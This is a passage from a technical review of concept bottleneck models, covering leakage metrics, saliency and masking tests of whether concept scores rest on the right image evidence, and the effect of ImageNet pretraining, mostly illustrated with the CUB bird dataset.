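In the red-wing example, where P scores 0.9 and Q scores 0.7, the true concept is always "present", so I(c; Y) is 0. The score always identifies the species, so I(ĉ; Y) and the leakage are both 1 bit. If one photograph in ten got the other species' score, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the species would remain, and the leakage would be about 0.53 bits. Rounding makes every score 1, so the leakage becomes 0.

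Scores of 0.90 and 0.89 would also leak exactly 1 bit, because mutual information depends on whether the scores separate the species, not how far apart they are. Shrinking the gap therefore doesn't lower leakage unless noise makes the two species' scores overlap.

Parisini and colleagues normalise their leakage scores. The natural scale for concept-task leakage is H(Y), the most information that any concept score could contain about the class. Dividing by H(Y) gives the red-wing leak a value of 1, the maximum.

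The other score is interconcept leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the information that two predicted concepts carry about each other beyond what their true values carry, or I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ). *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* instead defines it as the surplus information that one predicted concept carries about the true value of another. The two definitions can give different results. For example, if the wing and beak scores both vary with the background, they carry information about each other, but neither necessarily carries information about the other's true value.

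Both scores are averages, over concepts or over pairs, so a low score can hide a large leak in a single concept or pair. On CUB, one concept that leaked 1 bit about the species would add only 0.009 bits to the average over 112 concepts.

### Estimating information from a limited number of photographs

A soft score can take any value between 0 and 1, so each exact value may occur only once in the data. Counting exact values would then make every score appear to identify its photograph, and therefore its species. Researchers instead have to estimate how much the scores of different classes overlap.

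Parisini and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour method called the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, with three neighbours. In the simple case of one score and two equally common species, the method takes each photograph and finds the three others of the same species with the closest scores. It then counts the photographs of either species whose scores are no further away than the third of these. If that count is m, the estimate is roughly the average of 1 − log₂(m/3) bits over all the photographs. The estimate is 1 bit when the two species' scores never overlap, because m is then 3, and 0 when the scores are thoroughly mixed, because m is then about 6.

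This works only if the nearest neighbours are close. A concept embedding model's vectors often have 16 dimensions, and the same number of photographs is spread much more thinly over 16 dimensions than over one. Parisini and colleagues found that the number of dimensions biases the estimates, so comparing the leakage of a concept embedding model directly with that of a plain CBM is risky.

### Measuring all the scores together

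Leakage can also be invisible to any measure that takes concepts singly or compares them only with each other. Suppose the red wing and spotted breast are present in every photograph of P and Q, and these four cases are equally common:

| Species | Red wing | Spotted breast |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Each score is 0.9 half the time for both species, so neither score alone helps predict the species, and concept-task leakage is zero. Knowing one score doesn't help predict the other, so interconcept leakage is also zero. But the two scores together determine the species, because they match for P and differ for Q.

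Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure that covers this case. They ask how much the full set of scores reveals about the class to someone who already knows all the true concepts:

I(Y; ĉ | c) = H(Y | c) − H(Y | ĉ, c)

In the table above, the true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty and the scores remove it, so the measure gives 1 bit.

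To estimate the two terms, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts alone and another on the true concepts plus the scores. They compare how much probability each gives to the correct class. A classifier that can only guess between P and Q gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 1 bit. If the scores let the second classifier raise that probability to 0.9, its loss is about 0.15 bits and the estimated leakage is 0.85 bits. They also calibrate both classifiers, since overconfident probabilities would distort the losses.

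The leakage estimate will be too high if the first classifier is weak and too low if the second is. The second classifier has more inputs and can overfit, which may push the estimate below zero, even though true mutual information is never negative.

The researchers checked the method on artificial data in which they controlled the leak. Each example had 500 or 2,500 features. The first b features determined the true concepts, while the others fed into both the constructed concept scores and the class. Raising b left less information to leak, so the estimate should have fallen, and it did in nearly all set-ups. Estimates made with boosted decision trees (XGBoost) followed the expected trend more reliably than those made with random forests or a small neural network. Noise made the estimates less stable, and a few were negative in the smallest set-ups. In a first test on jointly trained soft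 CBMs, the estimates also behaved as expected when λ changed.

These tests used five classes and up to 10,000 examples. CUB has 200 classes with about 59 photographs each, which makes good probability estimates harder to get. A more basic problem is that if the true concepts identify the class, H(Y | c) is zero, so I(Y; ĉ | c) must also be zero, whatever the scores. CUB's class-level labels nearly do this when few species share the same 112 labels. The concept-task leakage measure still works in that case, because one yes-or-no concept supplies at most 1 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the class, and its soft score can supply more.

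### Impurity scores

Two older measures, the oracle impurity score and the niche impurity score, leave out the class and test whether a concept's score predicts other concepts. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) introduced both.

The oracle score starts from a table of AUCs. The cell in row i and column j records how well the score for concept i predicts the true value of concept j. A second table uses the true value of concept i in place of its score, which shows how far the concepts really go together. The oracle score is the distance between the two tables:

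(2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences between cells)

The factor 2/k, where k is the number of concepts, keeps the result between 0 and 1. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with three independent concepts, each concept's score predicted the other two concepts with AUCs of about 0.65, whereas the true values would give 0.5. If each score also predicted its own concept perfectly, the six differences of 0.15 would give an oracle score of about 0.24.

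The comparison with true values is useful because curved beaks and brown wings may occur together in real birds. But ordinary mistakes also raise the impurity score, even if the model leaks nothing. For example, the impurity score rises when a beak score often misses curved beaks and so has a low AUC for its own concept.

The niche score is meant to detect information spread over several concepts. For each concept, it sets aside a "niche" of the concept scores most closely associated with that concept, then uses AUC to measure how well the remaining scores predict the concept. It averages this AUC over all concepts and over a range of thresholds for niche membership. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* interprets 0.5 as no impurity and 1 as concept information dispersed over many scores.

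However, the niche score does not compare against the true values. On CUB, a few accurate concepts outside the niche may narrow down the species, and the species determines every class-level label. A perfect set of hard concepts could therefore look impure. Parisini and colleagues criticised both impurity scores and found their own measures more reliable.

### Watching what irrelevant concepts contribute

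Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiments suggest that a simpler way to test for leakage is to see how well a model does with concepts that shouldn't help. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends this to a whole concept list. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, then trains two linear classifiers on the few weakest, one with the true values and one with the predicted scores. It compares the classifiers' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses). If the predicted scores do much better, they must contain information about the class that the true values lack.

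This takes little compute and is easy to understand, but both classifiers are linear, so they would miss the difference between the matching and differing pairs in the table above. No weighted sum of the two scores can separate those pairs.

In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) introduce Irrelevant Concept Contribution, which is meant to measure how much a model's predictions depend on concepts that are irrelevant to the decision. They use it to compare architectures, training strategies and decision processes, and report that models can match the best image-classification results while using only relevant concepts that contribute positively.

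They call it the first metric to quantify leakage in CBMs directly, which is hard to accept given the 2023 impurity scores and Parisini and colleagues' measures. Unlike those measures, it does account for whether the label predictor uses the information in a score, and unused information can't affect the prediction. But it counts only reliance on the wrong concepts as leakage, and a relevant concept can leak too. For example, red wing may be a good reason to predict Q even when the label predictor is really responding to the 0.7.

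### Do the scores predict how a model behaves?

A leakage score is of little use unless it predicts something a user would notice. Parisini and colleagues first validated their two scores on hard CBMs, where both were near zero, as they should be. They then tested on eight datasets whether leakage is associated with poor responses to interventions. Their scores strongly predicted how models responded to interventions, and did so better than the impurity scores.

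A model's response to interventions is good evidence about leakage in plain CBMs. It is a poor measure for concept embedding models, because their vectors can keep information about the species after a concept is corrected, and that information may be why the model responds well.

Parisini and colleagues therefore measured the information in the vectors themselves. They found substantial leakage in concept embedding models whatever hyperparameters they chose. Stronger concept supervision did not fix this, and interconcept leakage even rose. This fits Almudévar and colleagues' point that the concept loss does not encourage minimality.

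Measuring the total surplus information doesn't separate Espinosa Zarlenga's benign leakage from harmful leakage, so a high score justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that corrections will fail.

### A near-zero score from a model that bypasses its concepts

The opposite mistake, trusting a low score, is easier to make. Skirzyński and colleagues demonstrate this mistake with computer-generated images of two fictional types of robot, Glorps and Drents, which differ in body parts such as feet and knees. They wrote the rule that links body parts to type, so they know which concepts matter and which are missing from the concept list.

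The models in the experiment below were trained on twelve concepts that an annotator might list after seeing a sample of robots. The sample included only six of the ten kinds of foot. In the test, 40% of the robots had a foot of a kind missing from the sample, and none of the twelve concepts could describe whether that foot was pointed or flat.

Besides a plain CBM and a concept embedding model, the researchers tested a probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a random variable, and an energy-based CBM, which learns how well an image, a set of concepts and a class fit together. They measured leakage in a single training run of each model.

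| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Change in accuracy when given its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

By both leakage measures, the energy-based model leaks far less than the others. But until someone intervenes, it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. The class information bypasses the whole concept layer, so it doesn't show up in the concept scores. The displayed concepts therefore explain less about the prediction than the plain CBM's leaky scores do.

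The last column comes from a test for this. The researchers intervened on each model with its own answers, rounding a concept score to present or absent and feeding it back as if a person had supplied it. This changes no stated concept, so a model that used only the concept values would keep its prediction. The intervention also makes the energy-based model predict from the concepts instead of the image, and its accuracy fell by 6 points. These changes were measured only on robots that the researchers' program selected for intervention. Those robots' predictions were the most likely to flip, so the effect over all robots is smaller.

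The plain CBM has the reverse mismatch. Its leakage scores are above zero, yet it loses no accuracy when it uses its own concept predictions. Its label predictor learned from true concept values, so the extra information in the predicted concept scores didn't affect the label prediction. Linear probes can likewise detect information that the label predictor doesn't use.

Skirzyński and colleagues fitted a probe to the foot vectors of a concept embedding model, using robots with kinds of foot that were absent from the model's training data. The probe told pointed feet from flat ones with at least 99% accuracy, so the vectors contained the missing concept. But a probe trained on the familiar robots was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The model encoded the shape of new feet in a form that its label predictor had not learned to use.

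The own-answers test also identified models that depended heavily on leakage. When CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labeled the same twelve concepts, a CBM's accuracy on the selected robots fell by 14.7 points after the program gave it the true concept values. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the CBM received its own answers, so most of the loss came from removing the exact scores rather than from changing the concepts.

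A check on real photographs supports the same conclusion, though it used only one training run. On 25 CUB species, a CBM with CLIP-based concepts was 84.8% accurate before any correction and 44.5% accurate after the program corrected every concept. With the same corrections, a CBM trained on the noisy image-level labels went from 39.6% to 70.6%. Choosing between the two by initial accuracy would favor the CLIP-based model, even though its predictions depended less on what its concepts were supposed to mean.

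### Low leakage is not grounding

All these measures compare concept scores with labels, and none uses the location of the evidence in the image. If a model computes its "curved beak" score from plumage and the score still matches every class-level label, it carries the same amount of information about the class as the true label, so its concept-task leakage is zero.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) confirms that the impurity scores have this limitation. It compares networks of different depths on synthetic images that contain two objects. Both impurity scores rated all the networks as clean, even though the networks differed in how much a concept's score depended on parts of the image where that concept did not appear. Finding this difference requires changing the image and checking how the concept scores respond.

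| Measure | What it detects | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-task leakage | Surplus information about the class in single concepts | Scores, true concepts and classes; an estimator suited to the number of dimensions | Information spread over several scores; bypasses; whether the label predictor uses the leak |
| Interconcept leakage | Surplus information that pairs of concepts share | Scores and true concepts | Leaks that concern only the class; bypasses |
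| Conditional information, I(Y; ĉ \| c) | Surplus information about the class in all scores together | Two well-calibrated classifiers and plenty of data | Any leak when the true concepts already determine the class; bypasses |
| Oracle impurity score | Single scores that predict other concepts too well | Scores and true concepts | The class itself; the difference between leakage and ordinary concept errors |
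| Niche impurity score | Concept information dispersed over many scores | Scores, true concepts and a rule for choosing niches | The difference between leakage and real correlations among concepts |
| Accuracy gap on irrelevant concepts | Concepts that predict the class better than their true values do | True concepts and classes, and a ranking of relevance | Patterns that a linear classifier cannot use |
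| Irrelevant Concept Contribution | Decisions that rest on irrelevant concepts | A way to tell relevant concepts from irrelevant ones | Leakage inside relevant concepts |
| Interventions with the model's own answers | Predictions that depend on more than the stated concept values | Access to the model, but no concept labels | The difference between leakage and honest uncertainty; information that survives an intervention |

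## How can we test whether a concept score rests on the right image evidence?

High concept accuracy does not show that a model's concept scores rest on the right image evidence. CUB's 112 concept labels are the same for every image of a species, so a network that recognised species perfectly could match all of them without using the bird's beak or wings.

High concept accuracies are also less impressive than they look. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) trained four CBMs on CUB and got concept accuracies between 94.9% and 96.9%. One of these models marks 24 of the 112 concepts as present for a Baltimore oriole. If those answers are right, marking every concept absent would be 79% accurate for that bird.

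### Tracing a score back to pixels

A saliency map gives each pixel a number for how much it contributes to one of the network's outputs. In a CBM, that output can be a single concept score, so the map for a well-grounded "leg colour" score should highlight the leg.

The simplest map is the gradient, ∂ĉⱼ/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the score for concept j changes when pixel i changes slightly. Gradients are noisy, so a method called SmoothGrad averages them over copies of the image with random noise added. They can also vanish when a score is close to 0 or 1 and hardly responds to any one pixel. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image x′, such as a black square, blending it gradually into the photograph x, and adding up the gradients along the way:

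(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ĉⱼ/∂xᵢ dt, with the gradient taken at x′ + t(x − x′)

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the concept score, dividing it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. Repeating this down to the pixels spreads the whole score over the image. Variants of the rule treat negative or very small contributions differently, and Furby and colleagues used three of them at different depths.

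Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to an independent and a joint CBM on CUB. They chose images on which both models predicted the displayed concepts correctly, so concept prediction errors can't explain the results. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and no method highlighted the leg for "leg colour".

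The evidence is a few example pictures, with no count of how often the maps missed. The joint model also used λ = 0.01, a weight at which Havasi and colleagues' joint model almost never got every concept right. But the maps from the independent model, which never received a task loss, were no better.

When Margeloiu and colleagues cut the bottleneck to one concept on knee X-rays, the joint model's error on the arthritis grade was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. A predictor given the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, so the joint model was passing on far more information than the concept's value. The independent model did about as badly as the predictor with true values. Independent training can therefore stop the label predictor from exploiting leakage while leaving the concept scores poorly grounded.

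Furby and colleagues found the same spread with LRP. Their concept predictor was a VGG-16, an older image network, pretrained on ImageNet. Relevance generally covered the whole bird, and the eye often stood out whatever the concept. On a photograph of a Bewick's wren, "brown crown" and "pointed wings" had nearly equal scores and nearly identical maps. The models also scored bill length on a photograph that didn't show the bill.

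Maps occasionally looked right. For a photograph of an elegant tern, the map for a dagger-shaped bill highlighted the bill, but so did the maps for other concepts. A single convincing map is therefore weak evidence and should be compared with maps for unrelated concepts.

Furby and colleagues measured the mismatch as the distance from each map's strongest pixel to the labelled position of the relevant body part. With LRP, this distance averaged around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. Two random points in a square of that size are about 156 pixels apart on average, so 100 is better than chance but is roughly what one might expect from a point somewhere on the bird. Integrated Gradients gave distances about a third larger on the same model, so part of the distance comes from the mapping method.

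### Can the maps themselves be wrong?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a simple test of whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. It replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and redraws the map each time. The network can no longer do its task, so a map that explains its output should change. Plain gradient maps did change, as did those from Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients backwards, kept producing the same map.

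A second check is to train the network on random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both checks. Most of the others produced much the same map for a handwritten zero whether the network was trained on real or random labels.

Whether a saliency method passes the randomisation test can depend on the setting. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) found that Guided Backpropagation did respond to random weights on chest X-rays. The paper counted a method as passing if randomising the weights changed the map at least as much as switching to a different patient's image would.

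*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) applied LRP to a VGG-16 and found that the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. Furby and colleagues used the same kind of network and the same family of methods on birds, so some of the relevance that "covers the whole bird" in their maps may be an artefact. Margeloiu and colleagues had already suggested in 2021 that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to CBMs.

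In a later experiment that serves as a control, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained CBMs on computer-generated images of three playing cards (*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*). The concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. When the researchers dealt the cards at random, LRP assigned about 70% to 80% of the positive relevance to the correct card for most concepts. For a network trained without a concept loss, it assigned 30% to 40% to the correct card, close to the one-third expected by chance.

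In another version, each type of hand always contained the same three cards, so the two and four of hearts always appeared together. For most concepts, the relevance no longer fell mainly on the right card, yet concept accuracy was 99.99%, the highest of all the versions.

LRP can therefore localise a concept when the model does, which makes it more likely that the diffuse bird maps reflect the models rather than a flaw in LRP. LRP could still fail on birds, because their parts touch one another, whereas the cards are flat, separate objects.

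Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) note in *xAI-CV* that a map does not reveal whether the network has learned "bird beak" or just "bright area". A faithful map can therefore support locality, but a "curved beak" score would still be poorly grounded if it responded to the beak's colour instead of its shape.

### Changing the rest of the picture

A more direct test is to alter the image and see whether the score changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, by Naveen Raman and colleagues, starts from a concept's local region, the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine the concept. For "tail colour", this would be the tail. The researchers define three measures, each averaged over concepts.

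- Locality leakage is the largest change in a concept's score that anyone can produce by altering pixels outside its region: max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|, where x′ and x are identical inside the region. An optimisation procedure searches for the worst x′. Despite the name, this has nothing to do with class information hidden in scores.
- Locality intervention compares real images. It is the largest difference in a concept's score between the image and any other image with the same true value for that concept.
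- Locality masking covers a region with black. The relevant version covers the concept's own region, and the irrelevant version covers the region of a concept that doesn't overlap with it. A model that respects locality should have a high relevant value and a low irrelevant one.

Locality intervention is the weakest of these as a test of location because it does not hold the concept's region fixed. In the red-wing example, two photographs that score 0.9 and 0.7 contribute a difference of 0.2 even if both scores come entirely from the wing. An ordinary concept error also raises the value.

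Raman and colleagues first used synthetic images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent of one another, so the network had no shortcut to learn. Networks with three to seven layers all reached perfect concept accuracy, but locality leakage was at least 0.4 in every network and above 0.9 with seven layers. Depth still had an effect when they held the number of parameters or the receptive field constant.

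In small fully connected networks, adding depth did not consistently raise locality leakage, though adding width sometimes did. It would be rash to extrapolate this to real backbones, which are much deeper. Changes to training helped little. Penalising large weights lowered leakage to 0.5 at best and reduced accuracy, while training on adversarially altered images left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9.

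The masking results cover the synthetic images, CUB, and COCO. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs, and its concepts were whether each of ten kinds of object was present. On CUB, the mask extended up to 30% of the image's width from the centre of the part, but excluded pixels closer to another part.

| Images | Model | Change in score, own region masked | Change in score, other region masked |
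|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Plain CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Synthetic | Probabilistic CBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | Plain CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Plain CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

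On CUB, masking the part of the bird that a concept describes changes the concept's score hardly more than masking another part, for every model. Covering the tail typically left the tail-colour prediction unchanged, and Raman and colleagues think the networks infer tail colour from the head or body. Filling the mask with average colours instead of black gave similar results, so the unnatural look of a black patch probably doesn't explain the finding.

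The synthetic rows are harder to interpret. The plain CBM had the worst possible locality leakage, 1.000, compared with 0.724 for the concept embedding model and 0.635 for the probabilistic CBM. By the masking figures, though, it is by far the most local of the three. (The table's caption says that the researchers did not evaluate masking on these images, so the figures need some caution.)

The two results can both be true, because locality leakage is measured by searching for the most damaging pixel pattern, which may look nothing like any image the network would ever be given. The plain CBM could be vulnerable to such patterns but still use the right shape on ordinary images. Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding and probabilistic models to improve locality, and their evidence is mainly the locality leakage results. In the masking results, only the probabilistic CBM on COCO supports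 the recommendation.

The researchers also varied how many of the dataset's concept combinations they included in training. When they included half, locality intervention fell to 0.06 on images with eight shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. They conclude that varied combinations help a network tell concepts apart. That is plausible, but removing combinations also removed every image that had them, so some of the benefit may come from having more data.

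### Why correlated concepts allow non-local predictors

Suppose "yellow belly" and "yellow breast" have the same value in 98% of photographs. A predictor that identifies yellow bellies perfectly and gives "yellow breast" the same value, without using the breast, is then 98% accurate on "yellow breast". The concept loss therefore does little to correct it.

Raman and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a predictor infers a concept from clues. Each clue is a particular value of another concept that the model already predicts perfectly. When a clue applies, it is right with a probability of at least 1 − α, and each clue applies to at least a fraction β of images. With s clues, a predictor can use the first one that applies, and guess if none does. Its error is at most

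α + (1 − β)ˢ

With α = 0.02, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the bound is 4.8%, about as accurate as real concept predictors on CUB.

The formula is less trustworthy than the idea behind it. The proof multiplies the chances that each clue fails to apply, which is valid only if the clues are independent, and a bird's colours usually aren't. The theorem also shows only that an accurate non-local predictor exists, not that training will find it. But the extreme case doesn't depend on the formula or the independence assumption. If two concepts always occur together, as the two and four of hearts do, a predictor can use either one's region for both without increasing the concept loss.

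### Are the model's main reasons in the image?

In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested the concepts that matter most to a prediction, since users are likely to read those. They examined post-hoc CBMs, which add concepts to a network already trained to classify, in this case a ResNet-18 trained on CUB species. For each concept, they took 100 images with it and 100 without, and fitted a linear boundary between the two sets of features. The concept's vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, and the concept score measures how far an image's features lie along it. A linear layer then predicts the species from these scores with 59.1% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the original network.

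Their first metric, concept global importance, is the cosine similarity between the label predictor's 200 weights for a concept, one per species, and the 200 human labels for that concept. The formula is θ·v / (|θ||v|), where θ holds the weights and v the labels. The metric ranges from −1 to 1. The researchers expected values near 1, but their results ranged from −0.63 for black eyes to 0.64 for a solid tail pattern.

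The black-eye result may mean very little. If all 200 weights for black eyes rose by the same amount, every species' total would rise equally and no prediction would change. The cosine similarity would still move towards 1, because most species in CUB have black eyes. A metric that can change this much while the model's behaviour stays the same is poor evidence about grounding. When the researchers calculated the similarity from average concept scores instead of weights, it was 0.82 for black eyes.

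The concept existence metric is easier to interpret. It ranks concepts by their contribution to the predicted class (weight times score) and measures what fraction of the top few are labelled as present in the image. The top concept was present in 49.3% of all test images and 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. Of the top five concepts, 41.2% were present across all test images and 45.8% across the correctly classified ones. In one example, the most important concept for an American redstart was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black.

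However, post-hoc concept scores can be negative, and a concept with a negative score and a negative weight contributes positively to the prediction. "This bird has no white throat" would be a sensible reason to predict a redstart, but the metric counts it as a failure because the concept is absent. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by score alone, the top one was present 84.3% of the time. Some of the gap between 84.3% and 49.3% may come from concepts whose absence is legitimate evidence, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

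The concept location metric uses a heatmap. Before the network averages its features over the image, it has a grid of positions with d features at each. The researchers multiply the features at each position by the concept's vector:

F = (1/d) Σₖ cₖ·Eₖ

Here Eₖ is the grid of values for feature k, and cₖ is the matching entry of the concept's vector. The average of F over all positions is the concept score divided by d, so the map accounts for the whole score and needs no gradients. The metric checks whether the labelled centre of the relevant body part lies within the map's most active area. It covers the 89 concepts that belong to a particular body part.

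| Share of image counted as active | Part inside it, top concept | Part inside it, top five concepts | Expected for a random area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 13.3% | 12.9% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 33.4% | 31.8% | 25% |
| One half | 59.0% | 53.9% | 50% |

The last column gives the size of the area, which is a lenient comparison because a map that always highlighted the middle of the photograph would probably beat it. The concept maps do only slightly better than chance. Aysel and colleagues admit that the heatmaps may not locate concepts correctly. One reason is that each position in the grid has a large receptive field, so activity over the wing can reflect information from the head.

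These results apply to concepts fitted to a network trained without concept labels. Aysel and colleagues expect a CBM trained on image-level labels to do much better, but they did not test one.

### Swapping concept predictors between models

If "red wing" means the same thing in two CBMs, the label predictor of one should work with the concept scores of the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) test this in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They train several CBMs from different random starts, pair each concept predictor with every other model's label predictor, and measure how much accuracy drops.

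On a synthetic task with five classes, the result depended heavily on the weight of the concept loss in joint training.

| λ | Accuracy with own label predictor | Accuracy after swapping | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |

At the two lower weights, each model encoded information in its concept scores in a way that only its own label predictor could use. Training one concept predictor with five label predictors at once, each given a random subset of the scores, raised the swapped accuracy at λ = 0.1 to 48.6%.

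On CUB, with λ = 1 and five joint models, swapping lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also shuffled the concepts before passing them to the label predictor, and accuracy fell to about 0.5%, which is chance level for 200 species. This rules out a label predictor that merely counts the concepts present. The researchers conclude that concept detection on CUB is mostly reliable.

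That conclusion holds for how well the models agree with each other and with the labels, but the test doesn't check which part of the image they use. If all five concept predictors inferred tail colour from the head, they would still be interchangeable. All five also started from the same ImageNet weights and learned from the same labels, which makes a shared shortcut more likely.

The averages also hide some sharp disagreements between the predictors. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five predictors scored "grey leg" at 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird, and the leg score contributed substantially to the uncertainty in that prediction. Two scores strongly indicate a grey leg and two strongly indicate the opposite, so the answer shown to a user of a single model would have depended on that model's random start.

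### When two tests disagree about the same model

Each of these tests relies on an assumption that the others avoid. Saliency and heatmap tests require the map to be faithful to the model. Masking needs no map, but it requires the network to treat a blacked-out part as missing, not as a black part. Both kinds of test also need the part's location, which CUB marks with only a point. The existence metric depends on accurate labels, and the swap test depends on using models that don't share a shortcut.

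Locality and impurity scores disagree for a different reason. Impurity scores use only unaltered images, while locality metrics measure which pixels can change a concept score. This is why Raman and colleagues' networks for two-shape images had low impurity scores at every depth, although their locality leakage varied widely. On unaltered images, each concept score followed its own shape and carried almost no information about the other shape. The other shape's region could still change the score, but this showed only when its pixels were altered.

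A model can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose the red-wing scores of 0.9 for species P and 0.7 for species Q depend only on the wing, and differ because P's red is slightly deeper. No change outside the wing would affect either score, so locality is perfect. But the score reveals the species, and therefore every other concept on which P and Q differ, so an impurity score should rise. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. When Raman and colleagues added a connection that let information bypass the concepts, as some remedies for leakage do, locality leakage stayed near 1 in networks with five or seven layers.

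In the playing-card experiments, models trained on randomly dealt cards placed their relevance much better than models trained on fixed hands, but their oracle impurity scores differed only modestly, at 0.21 and 0.26. A third group, trained on a balanced set of poker hands in which some cards tended to appear together, scored 0.19. Furby and colleagues tested both the random-card and the poker-hand models on poker hands, and they suggest that the random-card models scored slightly worse because they had not learned the correlations between cards in that test set. The oracle score also counts missing correlations as impurity, so it can penalise a model for keeping its concepts separate.

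## Does a backbone pretrained on ImageNet help or hurt grounding?

The VGG-16 whose relevance maps covered the whole bird and the five concept predictors that disagreed about a grey leg all started from ImageNet weights. Pretraining may have caused some of these faults, and it may also have prevented worse ones. It is hard to tell because so few people train a CBM on photographs without it. *CUB 200 Image Classification*, a practical guide, recommends ImageNet weights because an Inception-v3 trained on CUB alone would overfit. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) uses an ImageNet-pretrained Inception-v3 on CUB because Koh and colleagues did.

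### The two cases, as claims one could test

The argument for pretraining is that CUB is small. Its usual training split has 4,796 photographs, about 24 per species, while the standard ImageNet has 1.2 million. A network has to pick out beaks, feather textures and colours before it can score "curved beak", and 24 photographs per species may not be enough to learn that. A network that can't find the beak can still lower its concept loss by using a cruder cue, such as the bird's overall colour. If this is right, ImageNet weights should raise concept accuracy on image-level labels and make concept scores drop more when someone covers the part they describe. The benefit should be largest when concept labels are scarce.

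Some older evidence suggests that such networks contain useful detail about parts. In *Bird Species Categorization Using Pose Normalized Deep Convolutional Nets*, Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014) cut out image patches around detected body parts, rotated and scaled them into a standard pose, and classified the species from the network's features. Their best model was right 75.7% of the time, or 85.4% when given the true part positions. It used lower layers for the aligned patches and higher layers for the whole photograph. Their explanation is that later layers keep less and less information about where things are. This complicates the argument for CBMs, which usually read only the last layer.

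The case against starts from what ImageNet training rewards, which is telling classes apart. Suppose the backbone has a feature hₛ(x) that is 1 on photographs of species s and 0 on all others, and let cₛⱼ be the class-level label of concept j for that species. A linear concept layer can then compute

ĉⱼ = Σₛ cₛⱼ · hₛ(x)

On a photograph of a crow, only the crow feature is 1, so each concept score equals the crow's label for that concept. Every score is correct, but none depends on a beak or a wing as such.

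No ImageNet backbone has features this clean for all 200 species, but it has already learned features that help with some of them. *Birds look like cars* (2025) lists junco, bulbul, hummingbird, pelican and albatross among the ImageNet classes that overlap with CUB. The backbone may also have learned features for backgrounds. If open water helped it separate pelicans from juncos, it will have features for open water, and a concept layer can use those too. On this account, grounding should improve if the backbone never learned to separate kinds of bird, and concept scores from an ImageNet backbone should change more than those from other backbones when the background is swapped.

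Both mechanisms could operate in one network. Pretraining on ImageNet may produce both beak features and species features, and under class-level labels the concept loss is equally low whichever the concept layer uses. It is hard to tell afterwards which it used. For example, a linear probe recovered most concepts from Koh and colleagues' standard bird network, but it could have been using features for wings and beaks or features for the species.

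### A keypoint test on eight backbones

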